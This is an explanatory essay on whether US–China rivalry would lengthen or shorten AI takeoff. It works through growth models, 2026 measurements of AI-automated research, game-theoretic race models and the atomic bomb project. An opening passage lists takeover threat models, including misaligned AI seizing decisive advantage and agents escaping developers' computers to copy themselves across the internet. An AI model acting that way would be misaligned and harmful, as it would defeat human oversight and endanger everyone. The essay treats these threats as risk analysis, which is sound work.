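# Geopolitical rivalry as a cause of faster or slower AI takeoff

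## What takeoff speed is and where rivalry can change it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. People who study the risks of AI usually treat the speed as a technical question about how hard it is to improve an AI system and how much each improvement helps with the next. Governments might also lengthen or shorten takeoff by putting money and chips into AI, keeping chips from a rival, keeping discoveries secret, or agreeing with other governments to go slowly. If so, forecasting takeoff speed partly means forecasting relations between states, above all between the United States and China.

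The length of takeoff matters because it is the time people have to notice that an AI system is going wrong and to do something about it. What "going wrong" involves depends on the threat model, meaning a specific account of how misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) could come to take control. The main ones are these:

- One AI system gets so far ahead during a short takeoff that it has a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on all rivals together.
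- Many AI systems, already at work in companies and armies, turn on people at the same time.
- AI agents escape their developer's computers, copy themselves across the internet and become too widespread to remove.
- Humans hand over one decision after another until they hold no real power, with no single act of seizure. This is gradual loss of control.

A sudden seizure of power is easier to imagine if takeoff lasts weeks, whereas a takeoff lasting decades allows more time for a gradual loss of control.

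### Speed and arrival date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard early formulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into the improvement, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. The ratio is more a way of sorting arguments than a theory. Somebody who expects a fast takeoff must think that effort will grow faster than difficulty, usually because an AI able to do research adds its own work to the effort. Bostrom also gave durations, which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

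Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more precise test in 2018. As AI Impacts records it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output has recently taken more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. It would also change the world sooner than a sudden jump would, because AI would start transforming the economy before it became superhuman.

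However, output is an awkward measure because firms that adopt a new technology often spend years reorganising around it, and measured output can fall before it rises. People could lose the ability to regain control of AI well before output statistics change, or long after. Research ability is a better measure for questions about a few companies and states, because AI research can speed up several-fold inside one company without visibly changing world output.

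Takeoff speed is separate from the arrival date, which is when AI first reaches the level where takeoff begins. A race can change the arrival date without changing the speed. If two governments each double their spending on AI, both will probably reach human-level AI research sooner. Whether they then get to far superhuman AI any faster depends on the chips, people and ideas available at that point. Takeoff could even take longer if better algorithms come early while chip production stays on its old schedule, because takeoff would start with fewer chips.

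By contrast, delay can make takeoff faster by creating an overhang, a stock of unused chips or ideas that allows a sudden jump once a constraint goes away. Suppose a treaty stops large AI projects for two years while factories keep making chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that compute (the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI) is currently tripling each year. At that rate, takeoff would come later but go faster, because there would be nine times as much compute as before the pause.

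### Three feedback loops and a growth model

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguished three feedback loops. In the software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms used to make better AI, while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories. The loops run at quite different speeds, because a new algorithm can go into use within weeks, a new chip design has to pass through a factory first, and a new factory takes years. They also differ in how exposed they are to other governments. The software loop can run out of sight inside one company's data centres, but anything that involves chip production depends on a supply chain that crosses several borders.

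Most of the argument over very fast takeoff concerns the software loop, and economists have a standard way of writing it down. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a given stock of chips yields, and let I be research input. Then

growth rate of A = k · I^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra input helps. At λ = 1, twice the input gives twice the growth rate; below 1, part of the extra effort goes to waste because researchers working side by side duplicate each other. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same form and explains the step that closes the loop. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. Put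 that into the formula and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or, writing r for λ/β, if r is larger than 1.

In this example, λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. That factor is about 0.71 when r = 2 and about 1.35 when r = 0.7. Halving the research input makes every doubling take twice as long.

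| Length in months | r = 2 | r = 2, half the input | r = 0.7 | r = 0.7, half the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 4.2 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| 3rd doubling | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 21.7 |
| 4th doubling | 2.1 | 4.2 | 14.6 | 29.3 |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 | 3.0 | 19.7 | 39.4 |
| All five (32-fold gain) | 16.9 | 33.7 | 59.3 | 118.5 |

At r = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. That is impossible, so r has to drop at some point, as software nears whatever limit the chips impose. The columns show the effect of changing a project's input. If a government halves the input at r = 2, takeoff lasts twice as long, but each doubling still takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If it doubles the input at r = 0.7, takeoff lasts half as long, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before.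 So in this model politics changes how long takeoff lasts, but only the technology determines whether growth accelerates.

Setting λ = 1 maximises the estimated effect of politics. At λ = 0.5, halving the input makes each doubling take only 1.41 times as long, and a crash programme (a state-directed effort that spends far more than normal to reach one goal quickly) would have to quadruple the input to halve the time. A smaller λ also makes doubling times change less from one to the next for any given r. At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.71, and at r = 0.7 it takes 1.16 times as long, instead of 1.35.

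The neat division between politics and technology also rests on two simplifications, and politics matters more without them. The first is that research needs only thinking. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that experiments probably matter a great deal too, and that better software may not much reduce the compute they need. If so, the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth. Kwa cites a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If the labour is itself AI running on the same chips, doubling the chips still doubles research input, but doubling A raises it by only 46 per cent, which reduces an r of 2 to 1.1. The exponents describe today's companies and may not hold once AI does all the work, but where experiments are a bottleneck,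 the software loop is weaker and chips matter as much as ever.

The other simplification is the fixed stock of chips. Suppose r is 0.7, so that the software loop slows down on its own, but the stock of chips doubles every year. With λ = 1, software then settles into doubling about every five months for as long as the stock keeps growing at that rate. If the stock stops growing, each doubling again takes 1.35 times as long as the last. So when r is below 1, anyone who can halt the growth of the chip stock can make sustained fast progress slow down, which is a larger power than changing the time scale.

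### What anyone knows about r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below it. The essay also finds large problems in the underlying data, because estimating r requires measures of research inputs and the resulting progress, and both are measured poorly.

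*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which λ − β is 0.39, which is equivalent to an r of about 1.6 if λ = 1. Software then grows ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling took 6 months, the first nine would take just under two years.

Even if r is well above 1, the loop may not yet sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a condition for self-sustaining improvement, which is that the product of three factors must exceed 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that more capable AI brings, and the extra capability that better algorithms bring. The simple model with fully automated researchers takes the last two for granted, but while people still do part of the work, research effort rises less than proportionally with AI capability. The paper measures capability on the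 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and finds that each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to meet the condition. A rough calculation from the last two years of progress puts the actual figure lower.

Forecasts that combine all these factors are necessarily imprecise. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years in less than one at about 20 per cent. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong objected that half of the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would hide this. The objection is fair, because the percentages reflect what a few informed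 people believe. They also leave open the possibility that r is below 1 and no such explosion happens.

### How much AI research AI already does

Frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models, now publish some figures on how much of their AI research and development the models do. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

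To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Anthropic's own model was therefore grading Claude's contribution, which is a reason to treat the 26 per cent as approximate. The rise from under 1 per cent within six months is harder to attribute to grading bias, since any steady bias would have applied in February too. Even so, Claude led only about a quarter of the work and finished none of it alone, so it did not yet match human researchers. By that standard, takeoff at Anthropic had not begun in August.

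METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of speed, which a share of tasks does not measure. A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

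Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR does not accept payment for its work, though Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The finding carries some weight because it was unexpected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration shows up with the unreleased models, and Mowshowitz adds that someone looking at public models alone could still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

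A different method had given a similar answer in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa reasoned that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). Research also needs compute, so the overall speed-up is smaller, about 1.77 using Greenblatt's exponents. Kwa lists several reasons the estimate could be too high. AI may write wordier code, or code that nobody needed, and in an earlier METR experiment programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by about as much.

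AI's contribution is still uneven. Kwa quotes Anthropic's assessment in April that the gains lay more in engineering than in research judgement. But AI's judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. AI can also work unaided for longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

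OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, similarly reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Governments might not see takeoff begin. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that almost all public evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible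 that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR, a nonprofit, had access to internal data and still disagreed with the developer about whether the models had crossed the threshold. A rival state will know much less, and may well assume the worst.

### Where rivalry enters

Rivalry can affect takeoff speed by changing the total inputs to AI research, how concentrated those inputs are, how widely ideas are shared, and the freedom to stop. Some of these changes can speed takeoff up, while others can slow it down.

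Rivalry can raise or lower total inputs, I. A government that fears a rival may spend more on chips, power stations and researchers than any company would, which raises I and shortens every doubling. It may also block the rival's chip imports or damage the rival's data centres, which lowers the rival's I. The size of the effect depends on λ and on the stage AI has reached. While humans still do the research, nine times the compute gives only about 2.7 times the research input on Greenblatt's exponents. Once AI researchers run on those same chips, it gives about nine times.

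Takeoff speed also depends on how the inputs are divided. Two equal projects that keep their results from each other each run on half the chips, and at λ = 1 and r = 2 each needs 34 months for the 32-fold gain that a merged project would make in 17. If one project has two thirds of the chips and the other has one third, they need about 25 and 51 months. Dividing the world's chips between rivals therefore slows the leader, while a government that gathers its country's chips into one project speeds that project up. The division also determines the lead, which is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. With the unequal split, the lead is about two years by the end of the 32-fold gain.

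All of that assumes secrecy. If both projects publish everything, they work from a common A and lose little by splitting the chips, apart from duplicated effort. Decoupling, the separation of two countries' supply chains, research and markets, ends this sharing, so each side has to rediscover what the other already knows. Theft and published models restore some of it. Commercial competition alone already produces a fair amount of secrecy. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A government that regards algorithms as military secrets would presumably go much further.

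The freedom to stop may matter most, because a developer can pause when a pause is needed. In the worked example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes six weeks. A three-month pause at that stage triples the time people have to examine systems of that level, and lengthens takeoff by less than a fifth. But a developer can pause that long without falling behind only if it leads by more than three months or has a promise from its rivals that it can verify. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But Anthropic could take only one of the plan's three steps by itself, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The others need agreement among companies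 in democratic countries, and then between democratic and authoritarian governments.

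## Formal models of a race and what they say about speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, shows how much caution a lead allows. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

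Winning with a working AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team does not care who wins, to e = 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much caution a lead allows

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

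s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

With a lead of Δ, the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the follower would do better by overtaking. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. At e = 0.4, the same lead allows safety of 0.5, and a lead of 0.4 allows complete safety.

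Teams may know less than this. Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In each, a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and safety cannot exceed 1. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

- No information: no team knows any capability, even its own. Every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
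- Public information: every team knows every capability, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in each row. Whether public information is worse than private depends on the other numbers, because the two create danger in different situations. Only weak teams cut corners when information is private, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. Under public information, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind.

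The model's score determines who wins, but it has no units of time, so estimating speed requires an added assumption about how long precautions take. If complete safety would add ten months to a project, and partial safety proportionally less, then a leader with Δ = 0.2 finishes eight months earlier at e = 1 than it would with complete safety, and five months earlier at e = 0.4. The ten-month figure is invented, and both results depend on it. Later models often make a similar assumption explicitly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes that a team that ignores precautions moves faster than a careful one by a fixed factor that the modeller chooses.

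### Effort when the race is close

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams can skimp on safety but cannot work harder. Economists have studied effort directly in models of patent races, where each firm decides how much to spend on research and whether to stay in the race.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, begins with an extreme case. Two firms gain experience at the same rate, the more experienced firm is always more likely to make the discovery, and both would lose money if neither dropped out. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a competitor. Its rival foresees this and drops out immediately, however small the head start.

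This result disappears if the follower can jump ahead, for instance by being first to complete an intermediate stage or by speeding up before the leader notices. The firms then compete hard while they are nearly even, and the follower gives up once the gap is large enough. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, likewise found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), both firms intensify their research if the follower catches up.

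If states behaved like these firms, rivalry would speed up AI most when the two sides were nearly level, and both would have less reason to hurry if one had a large lead. But states may not behave this way, because they could have more to lose by dropping out. A firm that leaves a patent race loses a market but saves its research budget, whereas a government may believe that leaving an AI race would mean losing its independence.

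People in laboratory experiments do not follow the theory closely. Zizzo (2001), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the Harris–Vickers model and found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap between competitors as predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of the game ending after each further round. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. So a state that is losing may well take more risks instead of giving up.

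### Luck and mistaken beliefs about a rival

The formula Δ/e also assumes that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They let k be a state's capability minus its safety, and made its chance of beating a rival

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance wins. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches lead divided by enmity, as in the older model.

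More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the effect of information. In one worked case with high enmity, public information about progress is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, states that can see each other's progress take fewer risks on average.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states tend to see a race as decisive when they expect research to move fast. If so, expecting a fast takeoff gives states a reason to cut corners, even if takeoff turns out to be slow.

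They illustrate the model with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. When American officials learned of the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total was over 1,000. The false belief may explain why the build-up began, but the United States built most of its missiles after learning of the mistake.

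The effect of a large gap is also less settled than Δ/e suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of models a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. The leader's caution cannot prevent a desperate laggard from causing a disaster.

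### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

All these models take it for granted that the players want to win. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether a well-informed state would. They start from two assumptions behind the argument for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that the same assumptions make the race self-defeating in three ways:

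- War. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the rival can steal the work instead, it has less reason to attack, but the leader loses much of its advantage.
- Loss of control. A system able to defeat every military would be the worst possible one to lose control of. It would probably also have to come from a very rapid takeoff, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and a rapid takeoff leaves the least time to develop control methods.
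- Concentration of power. Whoever controls such a system could overpower their own country's institutions too, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

From this they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. These are the payoffs to one state in their example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
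|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's table fits the paper's description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Each state does better by matching its rival's choice. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever p is above one ninth. Even quite poor verification could therefore be good enough. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above one half.

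If mutual restraint were worth only 1.5, building would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, states value relative capability above absolute safety because defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than misalignment. Any state that pauses to improve safety becomes less secure if its opponent continues, so all states cut alignment work to the minimum.

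So the two sides disagree about whether a state would still want to build superintelligence if it were sure that nobody else would. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how the answer can depend on the danger. In their model, two firms advance until they choose to stop, and each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. On this account, the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* holds for states that share its view of the danger but fails for a state that thinks the risk is small. Convincing evidence of danger could lead such a state to prefer stopping if its rival also stops.

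Firms that agree about the danger may still fail to stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each suspect their rival will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster, even though two rational firms would rather stop together. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection of a rival's stop can make things worse at first, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop.

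### The case for competing

There is a case for competing even if superintelligence could not win a war outright. Prasad and Welch's *AI Race*, a reply to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, distinguishes definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite races, which have neither and in which the aim is never to be behind. It treats AI as an indefinite race, like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Even a temporary Chinese lead could be dangerous if Chinese leaders expected to lose it and thought they had limited time to act against Taiwan. A lasting lead could widen the gap in economic output, which decided the Second World War.

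Katzke and Futerman's argument does not refute this, because it applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. They accept that the United States might want to preserve a general technological lead, but say it could do so without racing to superintelligence. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because AI that automates AI research is useful for keeping a general lead and is also what would start a takeoff.

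Verification is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, but they concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or greatly reduce the compute it needs. A software feedback loop could produce such a reduction in compute.

*The Manhattan Trap* contains an example in which competing is the better choice. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so building is the smaller risk. The example treats the 20 per cent as fixed, but if American restraint, backed by inspections, would lower it to below 10 per cent, holding back would be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum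 (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that fear of a rival's decisive advantage supports cooperation as much as it supports racing.

China's intentions therefore matter a great deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They contrast this with American declarations such as Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right, an American crash programme meant to beat China might provoke it into racing. But they note that AI capabilities are hard to count or assess, unlike planes and missiles, so neither government can be very confident about what the other is doing.

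One compromise based on the formula Δ/e is to compete for a long lead and then use it to proceed cautiously. This works only if the leader slows down once it is ahead, and the effort to gain the lead may bring the dangerous period closer.

### Models in which the race determines the speed

In most of these models, the speed of the technology is fixed and the players choose how much risk to take, but a few models from 2026 let them choose the speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed below 1. Going beyond the safe level exposes both firms to a disaster. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing at full speed, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, and at intermediate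 risk either can occur.

Suppose g is one half and both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced. Pacing along the safe level makes any advance take twice as long, and both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a hazard of more than 5 per cent a year. They may race anyway, because each is tempted to take profit from the other. Pacing is harder to sustain if capabilities stay hidden until release, since a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. The paper is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

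*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing between companies shortens takeoff, defined as the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each decide what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. More of this research brings advanced AI sooner and improves a company's chance at a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before AI becomes dangerous. Racing companies use 50 per cent of their compute for this research, and takeoff lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximises their joint profits would cut the share to 0.06 per cent and lengthen takeoff to 69 months.

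The gap is so large because a racing company requires a much larger safety gain to accept delay. Under the common rule, one more month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, and most of the difference comes from its fear of losing the prize.

Gan chose the 18 months as an input and fitted the strength of the competition so that companies would race at that pace. Only the comparison with 69 months is a result, and it depends on an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 per cent, the common rule allows 0.72 per cent of compute for research, and the paper's formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months.

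The formula also implies that rivalry does much more to prevent a slowdown than to speed up takeoff, because only a drastic cut in research by every company would make a large difference. If more intense competition pushed research from 50 to 95 per cent of compute, the most the model allows, takeoff would shorten from 18 months to 14.6. Halving research instead would lengthen it to 22.1 months. If one company nearly stopped, its two rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and their takeoff would take about 20 months.

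Two assumptions produce this pattern. The first is that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. The second is that every company's compute doubles every six months regardless of what the company does, so a company that slows down has more chips when it reaches each later stage. If the stock of chips were fixed, halving research would lengthen takeoff to 25.5 months.

Gan finds that if every company published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In a purely technical model of the software loop, by contrast, shared ideas speed everyone up. Decoupling, which would reduce sharing, could therefore make research less efficient while giving each side more reason to hurry.

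Each company in the model has its own compute, so adding competitors adds chips and shortens takeoff, from 27.7 months with two companies to 14.6 with four. States competing for a limited supply of chips would instead take them from each other. Governments can also pay for new chip factories or cut off a rival's supply, but no player in these models can do either.

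## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949, as a case of war speeding up a technology

During the Second World War, the United States paid for a whole new industry to make the explosive material for an atomic bomb, and the Allies tried to slow Germany's reactor research by sabotaging the plant that supplied it. The bomb was ready less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission. Advocates of an American crash programme in AI often take the American bomb project as their model.

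### From a laboratory finding to a production programme

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in December 1938 and published the result almost immediately. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Several physicists soon saw that this might produce a chain reaction, and that a fast enough chain reaction would be a bomb. One of them, Leo Szilard, asked the others not to publish. A team in Paris published anyway, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

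In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved little. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment costing about $15 million in all, and three years of major commitment costing more than a hundred times as much. Fear of Germany was there from the start, so it cannot by itself explain the later increase in commitment.

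A credible British estimate did much to speed up the American bomb programme. An early published calculation had put the uranium-235 needed for a bomb at tens of tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two might be enough. The British MAUD committee followed this up and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and that a plant able to make ten a year would cost about $20 million. The head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then lobbied for a bigger effort. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took over the American programme, which now had a high-priority claim on scarce materials. This phase is usually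 called the Manhattan Project.

The American uranium-235 plants cost more than 40 times what the MAUD committee had estimated. Roosevelt might have hesitated if he had known the true cost, so the low estimate may have led to an earlier bomb.

### What war changed

Ord puts the cost of the American programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Both put peak-year spending at about 0.4 per cent of US output. That is a large share for one weapon, but the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of the American war effort. At its peak in June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million worked on it at some point.

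About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money went into building facilities. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 60 per cent of the budget, and the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State took 20 per cent. All the scientific work took 8 per cent.

The plants cost so much partly because the project tried several ways of making bomb material at once. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that works in a bomb, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. The Americans tried centrifuges, electromagnets and two kinds of diffusion, and they also made plutonium in reactors. Plutonium is much easier to purify, but it turned out to react too early for the simple bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. The physicists had to learn to crush a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives instead.

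The United States pursued both a uranium route and a plutonium route to the bomb, where a government with an ordinary budget would probably have chosen one. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But in 1942 nobody could tell which one would fail, and a government in a hurry may accept duplicated effort in case one does. The United States dropped one bomb of each type, three days apart, in August 1945. Ord attributes the similar timing partly to managers who could send more money to whichever route was falling behind, and partly perhaps to coincidence.

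War also made overruns easier to accept. The first estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project. In peacetime, officials would have had to explain in public why a programme cost many times its estimate.

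Haste also led to a worse choice of technology. The wartime teams gave up on centrifuges after practical trouble with their first designs, and the crash programme got a bomb sooner by building enormous plants that used other methods. After the war, small groups in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges proved about 50 times as efficient as those methods.

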